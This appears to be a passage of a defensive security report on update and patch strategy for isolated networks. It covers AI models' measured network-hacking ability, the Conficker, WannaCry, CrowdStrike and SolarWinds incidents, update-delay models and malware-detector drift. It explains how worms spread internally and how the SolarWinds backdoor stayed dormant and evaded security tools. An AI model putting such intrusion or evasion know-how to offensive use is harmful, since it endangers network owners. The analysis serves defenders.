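| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
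| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. Progress has been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier, weakly defended network, and AISI recorded success in only three of its ten attempts.

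The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' usual safeguards, a setup error gave them more initial access than planned, and nobody was defending the network. A successful run also doesn't prove that the model found an unknown software flaw (a zero-day), because an attack path can also consist of weak settings and excessive permissions. But the network had been through a careful design review, and a list of known flaws evidently hadn't revealed every way in. An administrator who had installed every available patch could face the same problem.

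The security company Irregular, which tests AI models on real software and hardware, provides more direct evidence on unknown flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category. AISI said its own results supported OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines this as either producing working zero-day attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

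Companies normally release such models with safeguards, so an attacker might need to bypass them, steal a model or wait for a comparable one with public weights. The wait may be short, since AISI found in 2025 that models with public weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on hacking tasks, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI cautioned that this might not hold for the abilities of Mythos and later models. A government at odds with the United States might also develop its own model.

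A true air gap would still hinder an AI-driven attack. In the AISI test, the model could spend hours trying things, seeing the results and adjusting its plan. Malware that has crossed an air gap on a disc can't contact a large model outside, and the model would be hard to smuggle in with it. An attacker could instead use AI beforehand to find a zero-day in software that the isolated network is likely to run, then carry in the finished attack. That would work only if the attacker had guessed the software and its settings correctly. On a classified network with two-way connections to others, or with a cooperative insider, the attacker might be able to learn and adjust.

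Because patches can't stop such an attack, defenders need to notice it from the intruder's behavior, such as a workstation suddenly copying files from a server it has never used. One of the missile-defense networks in the 2018 audit had no intrusion detection. Its administrators said their network security device lacked the capacity for it. In December 2017, officials had asked for money to buy suitable equipment, and nine months later they were still waiting for approval.

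## Worms that reached isolated networks before the patch did

The Pentagon's audits recorded unfixed flaws but little about the damage the delays had caused. Damage is better documented for *worms*, malware that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone opening a file. Conficker got into British and French military networks in January 2009, and a variant of WannaCry stopped factories at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018. Microsoft had released the relevant patch well before each outbreak.

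| | British forces | French navy | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch released | October 23, 2008 | October 23, 2008 | March 14, 2017 |
| Worm got in | January 6, 2009 | January 15 to 21, 2009 (reports differ) | August 3, 2018 |
| Age of the patch by then | 75 days | 84 to 90 days | 507 days |
| Recovery time | At least 10 days | Not published | 3 days |
| Stated cost | None published | None published | US$85 million |

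If a machine was still missing the patch on the day it was infected, its update lag was at least the age of the patch that day.

### Conficker in two military networks

Microsoft (2008) issued the Conficker patch outside its monthly schedule, warned that a worm could exploit the flaw and recommended installing the patch immediately. A few attackers were already using the flaw against chosen targets. Four days after releasing the patch, Microsoft reported that someone had published detailed attack code. Conficker appeared in late November, and a second version, discovered in December, could also spread through removable drives and shared folders. In January, an estimated 30% of Windows computers, including some in the military, still lacked the patch.

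The British infection began on January 6, and the Ministry of Defence was still fighting it ten days later. A spokeswoman called it one of the most severe attacks the ministry had ever faced (Kirk, 2009, *UK Ministry of Defence Stung by Rapidly Spreading Virus*). The Register (2009) later identified the worm as Conficker and said it had reached offices and desktop computers aboard warships. Digital Trends' *Mystery Virus Hits MoD* reports that after two weeks the ministry still didn't know how the worm had got in, and some sites were using the post or telephone instead of email.

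Some accounts said the worm had hit 24 air force bases and 75% of the Royal Navy's fleet. HITBSecNews' *Royal Navy warships lose email in virus infection* (2009) explains that the infected ship computers belonged to NavyStar, a network used for administrative tasks such as email and storekeeping. The ministry said the infections had shut down "a small number" of its systems and insisted that operations were unaffected. Both descriptions could be accurate if many ships each had a few infected office computers.

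In France, the worm spread through Intramar, an ordinary internal navy network. Officials suspected that it came in on an infected USB drive. The navy switched to telephone, fax and regular mail while it dealt with the infection, according to Claburn (2009), in *Windows Worm Didn't Ground French Planes, Official Claims*. The military also cut Intramar off from its other systems, but the worm had infected some computers at an air base and in an army signals regiment. The newspaper Libération reported that detail, according to Infowarrior's *French fighter planes grounded by computer virus*, a mailing-list copy of a press story.

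The most famous claim about the outbreak, that it grounded the navy's Rafale fighter jets, also came from Libération. The newspaper said the jets could not download their flight plans on January 15 and 16 and eventually got them through another system. BetaNews' *Conficker virus grounds French fighter planes* (2009) puts the number at three. A defense ministry spokesperson denied that the worm had grounded any. The safest reading is that a few aircraft may have lost their usual source of flight plans for two days.

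The dates are also uncertain. According to the press story, the navy detected the worm on January 21, nearly a week after the trouble with the jets. Either the worm went unnoticed for days or one of the dates is wrong. Cenciotti (2009), in *French Navy Rafales grounded by a computer virus*, dates the patch to October 15, which would overstate the lag by eight days.

Reports also differ on how far the worm spread. According to the press story, it affected the whole network, while a navy spokesman quoted in StratPost's *French Naval Rafales grounded by virus* said 99% of the network was safe. Both accounts can be true, because the navy told staff not to switch on their computers, so nobody could use the network normally even if only 1% of its machines were infected.

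The missing patch may not explain all the infections, because Conficker's December version could also infect a patched computer when someone plugged in an infected drive or when the worm guessed a weak password to a shared folder. Cenciotti says the French military had not installed the patch, but it is unclear from the British ministry's public statements whether its machines had it.

### WannaCry in TSMC's factories

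On the evening of August 3, 2018, TSMC staff made a mistake while installing software for a new production tool, and a worm spread once they connected the tool to the company's network (TSMC (2018)). Nobody had isolated the tool or confirmed that it was free of malware, according to ZDNet's *TSMC says variant of WannaCry virus brought down its plants* (2018). The worm reached other production tools and the automated systems that move materials around the factories. These machines ran Windows 7 without the patch described in Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017).

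WannaCry ransomware normally encrypts files and demands payment, but NetSec.news' *Recent WannaCry Attack on Chip Manufacturer Expected to Cost $170 Million* says it encrypted no drives at TSMC. The damage came from machines that crashed or kept restarting. TSMC had about 80% of the affected tools working again by 2 p.m. on August 5 and the rest by August 6.

In its annual report, TSMC attributes the outbreak to an error by its own staff and adds that its firewalls didn't stop the worm from spreading. "This is purely our negligence", chief executive C.C. Wei told reporters, according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*. Early reports of a hacker attack were wrong. The Hacker News (2018) says a supplier installed the tainted software and that more than 10,000 machines were infected, a number that doesn't appear in TSMC's own statements.

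The cost is also easy to overstate. ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* said the virus could cost the company $255 million, or 3% of its quarterly revenue of about $8.5 billion. That percentage was TSMC's first forecast of the effect on that quarter's sales, and the company expected to recover the delayed shipments in the next quarter. On August 6, Wei lowered the estimate to no more than 2%, or about $170 million, according to SupplyChainBrain's *iPhone Chipmaker Blames WannaCry Variant for Plant Closures* (2018). In October, TSMC (2018) said it had already made up about 75% of the affected shipments.

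In its accounts, TSMC recorded a loss from the virus of NT$2,596 million (US$85 million), a third of the early figure. The loss was about 1% of the quarter's revenue, which fits the company's estimate that the virus reduced its gross margin by about one percentage point.

### Why a worm spreads quickly once inside

Both worms attacked the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers. Firewalls at the edge of an organization normally block file- and printer-sharing traffic, and Microsoft's 2008 bulletin recommended them as protection against attacks from outside. Computers inside the organization need that traffic, and Microsoft warned that blocking it could disrupt file sharing, printing, logins and the system that distributes settings to office computers.

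Internal networks therefore tend to leave the path open, and a worm can find victims by trying one address after another. National Taiwan University's May 2017 analysis, *讓人想哭 WannaCry 勒索病毒*, explains that an infected computer scans its local network for others that accept file-sharing connections. On Windows XP, Conficker could exploit the flaw without a password.

A simple model shows how the share of patched machines affects the outcome. Imagine an internal network of 1,000 computers on which each infected machine attacks ten others, chosen at random, before staff disconnect it. An attack succeeds only if the target lacks the patch. If *u* is the unpatched share, an infected machine initially infects an average of

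*R* = 10 × *u*

others. When *R* is above 1, the worm can keep growing until it runs short of unpatched machines. When *R* is below 1, it dies out.

| Patched machines | *R* | Unpatched machines | Typical number infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 500 | 497 |
| 80% | 2 | 200 | 159 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 50 | 2 |

The first three rows assume that the worm doesn't die out by chance at the start, which would happen about one time in six when 80% of the machines are patched. Patching half the machines does almost nothing to protect the other half. Patching more than 90% also protects the unpatched machines, because nearly all of the worm's attacks hit patched machines and fail.

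That threshold depends on how many machines the worm can reach. If filtering inside the network cuts the number of attacks per infected machine from ten to five, patching 80% is enough to stop the outbreak. If each infected machine can attack 100 others, even 95% isn't enough, and the worm will infect almost all of the 50 unpatched machines. TSMC later addressed this problem by strengthening its firewalls to keep viruses from spreading between tools and between factories, and by adding an automated system to stop staff from installing unprotected tools.

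An isolated network is especially likely to be in the top row of the table. Computers on the internet get patches at different times, so some are already patched when a new worm appears. If a whole isolated network gets its patches from one disc, every machine lacks the patch until that disc arrives.

Isolation can also disable a defense. WannaCry's original version tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. In 2017, a researcher used this "kill switch" to contain the worm, but it works only on computers that can reach the internet, as APH Networks' *TSMC Blames WannaCry for Manufacturing Disruption* points out. If the variant at TSMC still made this check, the lack of an internet connection would have let it keep running. The owner of an isolated network could set up an internal server to answer at that address. The only threat intelligence needed is the address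 itself, a few dozen bytes, and no production machine has to restart.

### How much of the delay came from isolation

None of these networks had a complete air gap. NavyStar connected to wider networks by cable in harbor and by satellite at sea. France's defense ministry told parliament in August 2009 that its ordinary networks reached the internet through monitored gateways and that only the most sensitive were completely separate (Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 53067*). Sicmar, the navy's more sensitive network, escaped Conficker, according to Cenciotti. TSMC's factory computers had no internet connection, Notebookcheck reports, but the worm could travel between its plants in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan.

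Administrators could probably have sent the Conficker patch over the military networks' existing connections. Limited satellite capacity may have slowed delivery to ships at sea, but it can't explain why offices on land were still vulnerable after 75 days. Slow testing or approval, or neglect, is a more likely cause, although neither ministry published an explanation.

Judging by TSMC's recovery, getting the patch across the boundary and installing it would account for less than a week of the 507 days. The company patched the affected systems as part of a three-day cleanup, and a patch carried in on a weekly disc would have waited an average of 3.5 days. Some of the remaining time may have been a justified wait for a shutdown or a tool maker's approval. But WannaCry had been spreading around the world since May 12, 2017, so the exposure lasted at least 448 days.

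Even a fairly slow patching schedule would have been fast enough. WannaCry broke out 59 days after its patch was released, and Conficker reached the British network 75 days after its own. Even a site that received patches by weekly disc would have installed both with at least four weeks to spare if it met the 30-day limit from the Pentagon audit.

### How often a late patch leads to an outbreak

These outbreaks became news because they stopped something important. Isolated networks that were just as far behind on patches but escaped infection went unreported, which makes late patching look more dangerous than it is. Owners also keep some infections quiet, which makes it look safer. Suppose 1,000 isolated networks are missing a patch and the press reports two outbreaks. The infection rate is 0.2% if those were the only two, but 5% if another 48 owners said nothing.

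France's foreign ministry told the Assemblée nationale that Conficker had infected only seven of its 16,000 machines and had not spread. Few people outside parliament would have heard of such a minor incident. TSMC had also had viruses before 2018, but none had shut down a factory, according to Fortune's *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus* (2018).

The closest thing to an official rate is a count of virus incidents in the armed forces and defense agencies that the British government gave parliament in May 2004, before either outbreak (Hansard (2004)). The entries add up to 71 incidents, 21 of them on standalone machines. Removing the malware and restoring normal operation typically took from hours to two or three days. One virus, Lovgate, forced staff to isolate and clean more than 4,000 workstations at about 30 sites.

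Standalone machines accounted for 30% of the incidents, but the risk to any one machine can't be calculated without the total number of standalone machines. "Standalone" also didn't always mean air-gapped, since one of the 21 was an internet computer separate from the ministry's own networks. The count doesn't show which machines were missing a patch. The ministry doesn't appear to have published a similar count since, and no later survey seems to give an infection rate for isolated networks that were patched late.

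Wei's comments allow a very rough estimate of TSMC's outbreak rate. He said the company had installed "tens of thousands of tools" without such an outbreak, according to SupplyChainBrain. If the number was 30,000 and TSMC installs 2,000 a year, that is one outbreak in 15 years. At $85 million per outbreak, the average cost would be about $5.7 million a year, which TSMC could compare with the cost of stopping production to install patches.

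But a rate based on a single event is extremely uncertain. With these assumptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one outbreak every three years to one every 600. Most of those installations probably also predate WannaCry, so the past rate may be a poor guide to the risk from modern worms.

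## Harmful updates and the case for waiting

TSMC's factories stopped because the company had left a patch uninstalled for more than a year. Sometimes, though, the update itself causes the damage, and the organizations that install it first suffer most. Waiting a day would have spared a company the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows computers. A company would have had to wait roughly six to nine months to avoid the *backdoor*, or hidden way in, that attackers put into SolarWinds software in 2020.

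### CrowdStrike's faulty content file

CrowdStrike's security software runs a *sensor* on each protected computer. In 2024, customers could choose to keep the sensor one or two versions behind the latest release, but they could not do the same for *Rapid Response Content*, small data files that list suspicious behavior for the sensor to look for. These files do much the same job as antivirus signatures.

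According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a sensor version in February 2024 that supported a new type of detection rule, and it issued four such rules in March and April without trouble. It released two more on July 19 at 04:09 UTC. One of them crashed Windows, and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. By then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Machines that were offline for the 78 minutes between release and withdrawal were not affected.

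The new rule type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules needed it, and the sensor crashed the machine by trying to read past the end of its data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted anything in that field. A separate program that checked new rules was written on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. A customer who had tried the file on one spare Windows computer would probably have seen the crash within minutes.

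CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, so any longer wait could have been enough to avoid it. A day is more realistic because it gives the vendor time to notice a fault and warn customers. Staff on an isolated network also need to check for withdrawn files just before they install anything. Without that check, staff who downloaded the CrowdStrike file at 05:00 and carried it in the next day would have installed it long after the vendor withdrew it. A site that fetched updates once that week, at a random time, had about a 0.8% chance of downloading during those 78 minutes.

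### The SolarWinds backdoor

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the company and tampered with the system that builds Orion from its source code, adding a backdoor to the finished program. They did not change the stored source code, and SolarWinds' programmers could not have found the backdoor by reviewing that code. The company then signed the altered program with its genuine certificate, so a signature check at a network boundary would have passed it. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

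The dates below come from SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) and CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The attackers test whether they can insert code into Orion |
| February 20, 2020 | They start inserting the backdoor |
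| March 24, 2020 | SolarWinds signs an altered file |
| June 2020 | The attackers remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| December 12, 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |
| December 13, 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings, and CISA orders federal agencies to disconnect affected devices |

A customer would have had to wait 264 days to avoid the file signed on March 24. For an altered release from June, the wait would have been five and a half to six and a half months. A 30-day wait would have delayed the backdoor by only 30 days. SolarWinds was also fixing ordinary flaws in Orion during this time, and a customer who waited nine months to install each release would have gone without those fixes.

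Isolation would have worked much better than waiting against the SolarWinds backdoor. FireEye found that the backdoor stayed dormant for 12 to 14 days and then checked for security tools. It then tested for a connection by looking up a SolarWinds internet address before it tried to reach the attackers' server for instructions. On a server with no internet access, it could not get past the connection test.

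SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* confirms that such servers could not have been affected. As many as 18,000 customers downloaded the altered versions, but the company estimates that the attackers used the backdoor against fewer than 100. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* cites a White House official's slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and about 100 private organizations. The difference may be because the attackers also got into some networks by other means, such as guessing passwords.

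This protection worked because the attackers were spying and needed to send commands in and get information out. An attacker who wanted to shut down a power station could build an update that did its damage on a fixed date without contacting anyone, and an air gap would not stop it.

Even after a tampered Orion update had installed a backdoor, CISA's recovery advice favored fast patching once the software was isolated. Organizations that had the backdoor but no sign of further intrusion could rebuild Orion, block its communication with the outside and then install later updates within 48 hours.

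### Seven days as a rule of thumb

Open-source programmers routinely delay updates on purpose. Their projects rely on *packages*, shared code that software tools download and update automatically. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version and get it into many projects before anyone notices. In March 2026, this happened to axios, a package for the programming language JavaScript. A setting called a *cooldown* makes the tools ignore each new version until it has been public for a set number of days.

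William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks of this kind. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. The true share may be lower, because the sample is small and excludes attacks that are still undiscovered.

Projects that delay updates now usually choose seven days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects over the ten months after GitHub added cooldowns to its update tool. Only 135 had adopted them, but 64.3% of the general delays they set were for seven days.

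Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Woodruff answers that security companies have a financial incentive to find malicious packages quickly, so nobody has to be a victim. That answer works well for public packages, which anyone can scan, but less well for SolarWinds, because FireEye found the backdoor while investigating its own breach. If every Orion customer had waited nine months, the discovery would probably have come later too.

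The objection matters little in practice for isolated networks. These networks are a small share of most vendors' customers, so their waiting hardly affects how soon someone finds a bad update.

### Calculating the best delay

As a site waits, the risk of installing a bad update falls, because other people have more time to find the problem. The risk from the flaw that the update fixes rises once attackers know how to exploit it. If a site installs an update *d* days after its release, a simple model gives the total risk as

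risk = *b* × 2^(−*d*/*h*) + *r* × max(0, *d* − *a*)

Here *b* is the chance that the update is harmful, and *h* is the number of days it takes for someone to catch half of all harmful updates. A working attack on the flaw appears after *a* days, and from then on the site has a chance *r* of a successful attack each day. The model assumes that a bad update and a successful attack do equal damage.

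The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10 in 10,000 updates are harmful and an isolated network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being successfully attacked each day. Let *h* be three days. A fifth of the harmful updates are then still uncaught after a week, which matches Woodruff's figure of eight out of ten.

If a working attack appears after one day, installing the update immediately carries a risk of 10 in 10,000, all of it from the update. Waiting 30 days almost eliminates that risk but leaves the flaw exposed for 29 days, so the total is 29 in 10,000. The total is lowest when another day of waiting would add as much risk from attackers as it removed from bad updates:

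*d* = *h* × log₂(*b* × ln 2 / (*h* × *r*)) = 3 × log₂(2.31) ≈ 3.6 days

At that point the total risk is 7 in 10,000. The table gives the best delay for other attack speeds. The last column is for a more exposed network, where a successful attack is ten times as likely each day.

| Working attack appears after | Best delay, isolated network | Risk at that delay (per 10,000) | Risk with a 30-day delay (per 10,000) | Best delay, exposed network |
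|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 28 days | 0.02 | 2 | 28 days |
| 14 days | 14 days | 0.4 | 16 | 14 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 2.0 | 23 | 7 days |
| 1 day | 3.6 days | 7.0 | 29 | 1 day |
| 6 hours | 3.6 days | 7.7 | 30 | 6 hours |

When attacks take a week or more to appear, the best policy is to install the update just before they do, since waiting adds no risk until then. As AI helps attacks appear sooner, the best delay shrinks. On the isolated network, it stops shrinking at 3.6 days because the boundary keeps the daily risk low enough that a short wait is still worthwhile. The exposed network should install the update as soon as an attack exists.

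In practice, nobody knows when an attack will appear. The model also assumes that people catch nearly all harmful updates within a month, which wasn't true of SolarWinds. A backdoor that stays hidden for nine months adds about the same risk at every delay in the table, so it raises the total risk but hardly changes which delay is best.

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) estimates how much delaying updates raises the risk of compromise for connected companies. It uses data on more than 350 hacking campaigns by skilled, persistent groups between 2008 and 2020 to compare update schedules for five common Windows programs. Under an optimistic assumption about timing within each month, a targeted company that always updated immediately would have been compromised 22% of the time, compared with 58% for a one-month delay and 72% for a three-month delay.

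These percentages apply only to companies that such a group has already chosen to attack through a flaw in one of the five programs. They would be too high for an isolated network, which is harder to reach. On the other hand, the data come from before AI sped up the writing of attacks.

Di Tizio and colleagues also found that a company could skip most updates with only a small increase in its chance of compromise. With a one-month delay, a company that installed only the updates that fixed publicly known flaws would install 44 updates instead of 357, and its chance of compromise would be 61% instead of 58%. If every update is equally likely to be harmful, the company could also expect to install 88% fewer harmful ones. This may be the best trade-off available to an isolated site, since it would also have fewer updates to test and carry in.

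### Separate queues and staged installation

The best delay depends on the update, so a site needs more than one queue. A signature set loses value daily and takes little time to test, so holding it for a day is reasonable. A program update that fixes a known flaw can wait several days, and one that only adds features can wait for the next planned shutdown.

A weekly disc doesn't provide a dependable waiting period. Program updates that come out at random times are on average 3.5 days old when staff download them, but some are only an hour old. Signatures get no wait because staff take the newest set. To get a one-day wait, they could take the previous day's set instead. In the earlier plant example, this would raise the average age of the installed signatures from four days to five.

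Staged installation limits the damage when a bad update gets through. CrowdStrike now releases each new rule to a small group of machines first, watches how they behave and then moves on to larger groups. It also lets customers decide where and when to install the rules. If CrowdStrike had stopped the July 2024 release after sending the file to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 80,000 would have gone down instead of more than eight million.

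Operators of an isolated network have to stage updates themselves, because the vendor can't see how their machines are behaving. A plant with 40 computers might update one, then five, then the rest. CISA's 2018 antivirus guide recommends that staff back up each working machine before updating it, if possible, so that they can restore it quickly.

Stages that last a few hours would have missed the SolarWinds backdoor, which did nothing for about two weeks. A test copy of the network could have revealed it, but only if the copy imitated the internet. Staff would run the update there for at least three weeks, let a dummy server answer its requests and record every address it tried to contact. They would have to record from outside the test machine, because the backdoor stayed inactive when it found certain security tools. Few sites have enough people to test every program this way. The testing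 makes most sense for programs with wide access to other machines, which SolarWinds' Orion usually has.

### Emergency routes

Some patches can't wait in the normal queue because attackers are already exploiting the flaws they fix. An emergency route lets staff run a shortened test and bring in a single patch within hours, for example on a special disc or through a data diode.

The site has to decide who may declare an emergency. If a vendor can mark its own update as urgent to bypass the wait, an attacker who has taken over the vendor's systems can do the same. A commenter on Brockmeier's article raised this problem for open-source packages. One solution is to require confirmation from a second source, such as CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. An attacker would then have to deceive both the vendor and CISA.

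Even an urgent patch needs some testing. In November 2026, a series of outages hit organizations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials see a higher risk of downtime when organizations rush to fix flaws.

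The NSA's outage affected its classified internal network, according to the journalist Nicole Perlroth, whose account is cited in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026). McAfee also cites a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that the NSA and Wall Street executives had told members of Congress the outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses found by AI. If both accounts are right, patching disrupted a classified network. Too few details are public to tell whether a longer test would have prevented it.

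### Protecting the update server

An update server is an attractive target because many computers install whatever it sends them. The October 2025 flaw in Microsoft's update server, WSUS, had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It affected Windows Server 2012 through 2025, according to The Record's *CISA releases warning about Windows Server Update Service bug*.

Microsoft released its incomplete first fix on October 14, then the emergency fix on October 23 after someone had demonstrated a working attack, according to mnemonic's *Microsoft with out-of-band update for Windows Server Update Service vulnerability*. CISA issued an urgent alert the next day, as experts warned that hackers were exploiting the flaw. A site that had installed the first fix immediately still needed the second.

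With a seven-day hold on all patches, a site would have installed the first fix on October 21 and the second on October 30. An emergency route triggered by CISA's alert could have brought in the second fix on October 25, allowing a day for a short test and the transfer. Staff should install such a patch on the update server before any other machine. On a closed network they may have to do it by hand, since a vulnerable server is a poor choice for delivering its own fix.

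The immediate danger was to WSUS servers reachable from the internet. A WSUS server inside an isolated network is much safer, but an intruder already on that network could use it to spread to the computers it serves. The staging server on the low side needs to fetch updates from the internet, but it doesn't need to accept incoming connections from there, so a firewall can block them.

CISA's 2018 guide recommends running the antivirus, WSUS and patch servers on separate physical or virtual machines, so that a break-in at one doesn't immediately give the attacker the others. It also advises limiting the traffic each can send and receive. The guide's network diagram puts all three on one server, which CISA acknowledges is riskier.

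## How fast AI detectors lose accuracy without new data

Concept drift, the change over time in attackers' methods and in ordinary software, lowers the accuracy of detectors based on machine learning. These detectors should still age more slowly than antivirus signatures, because they learn statistical patterns from large numbers of harmful and harmless programs and can often recognize new programs that resemble the old ones. Researchers measure the loss of accuracy by training a detector on older programs and testing it on later ones.

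### Why random splits hide aging

Many studies shuffle their samples, train on perhaps 90% of them and test on the rest. Suppose a new malware family appears in June and the collection contains 100 variants of it. After shuffling, about 90 end up in the training set, so the detector has already been trained on close relatives of the ten or so in the test set. In real use, it would have to detect the first variant without having been trained on any. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), random splits and splits by date measure different things, and only a split by date shows how a detector will perform after deployment.

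Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how large the difference can be. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it. They trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. Their main score was F1, which combines *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) with *recall* (the share of malware that the detector catches):

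F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. Drebin, a well-known detector, scored 0.91 with shuffled samples but 0.58 when all the training apps were older than the test apps. MaMaDroid, another detector, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A high share of malware in the samples can hide this decline. When 90% of the training and test apps were malware, a far higher share than phones encounter, MaMaDroid's score on the later apps rose to 0.96.

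Splitting by date also changed which detector looked best. Drebin and a neural network did about equally well on shuffled samples, but with the split by date, Drebin was better for the first few months and the neural network was better over the full two years. The owner of an isolated network might therefore choose Drebin if new models arrive every month and the neural network if they arrive once a year.

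To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced *area under time* (AUT), the average of a score across successive test periods. For *N* periods with scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the formula averages each neighboring pair and then averages the results:

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*N* − 1)

If a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in four successive months, the pairs average 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so

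AUT = (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.75

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) object that AUT ignores how many files each period contains. If the last month in this example had 700 files and the others had 100 each, an average weighted by files would be 0.66. AUT also doesn't show whether scores are rising or falling. A detector that scored 0.75 every month would have the same AUT as one that had already dropped to 0.6.

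### How steep the decline is

Without new data, a detector's accuracy can fall steeply over several years, but the decline is uneven. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. A common type of detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 had an F1 of 0.97 on other apps from those years, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on average for 2018 to 2025. False alarms stayed below 2%, but the detector missed 64% of the malware from 2018 onward. It did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018, so a detector's age alone doesn't determine its accuracy.

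Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows malware detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated 2019 to 2022. The best detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.78. It relied on expert-chosen features, such as which Windows functions a program uses. The score of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. The later files came from a different collection, so part of the drop may reflect differences in how the files were gathered.

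Detectors can lose very little accuracy over a few months. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a year of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94% of the malware with a false alarm rate of 1%, and they concluded that such detectors can withstand several weeks of drift.

The same detector did worse on unfamiliar malware. On a scale that summarizes precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.997 on the whole test, 0.90 on families absent from its training data and 0.57 on malware that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. Malware made up half of the whole test but only 1% to 2% of the other two, which lowers their scores somewhat. This doesn't explain why the detector scored lower on the evasive malware than on the new families, because the evasive test contained a larger share of malware.

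An aging detector can also raise more false alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a Windows detector on three months of files and followed it for the next eleven. The detector remained very good at ranking malware above harmless files, but a threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% in the worst month. On a network with 1,000 new harmless files a day, that would mean about six false alarms a day instead of one. Staff can correct this without importing anything by resetting the threshold using harmless files from their own network.

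### How much retraining helps

Retraining a detector on a small number of well-chosen samples can give more than half the benefit of retraining it on all new samples. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all new apps, its AUT over two years rose from 0.58 to 0.82, but this required labeling 71,988 apps as malware or benign. When they instead labeled only the 1% of apps each month that the detector was least sure about, the AUT reached 0.71 with 709 labels in total. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand, so 709 would take about nine days and 71,988 about 900.

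The main 2026 study, *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026), found much the same for Android. It tested detectors on ten quarterly batches of about 13,750 apps each. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one detector caught 74.9% of the malware without retraining and 82.2% when retrained on every new app. With labels for 1% of each batch, or about 138 apps a quarter, it caught 78.6%, again about half of the gain from full retraining.

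On Windows, a detector that was never retrained caught 57% of the malware, while one retrained monthly caught 87%. Labeling only 10% of the new files brought the rate to 85%. The detector was first trained on only one month of files, so retraining gave it much more data as well as newer data. A mature product would probably lose less without retraining. Most isolated sites also couldn't label enough files themselves, since 10% of this collection is close to 150,000 files, so a vendor would have to supply the labels.

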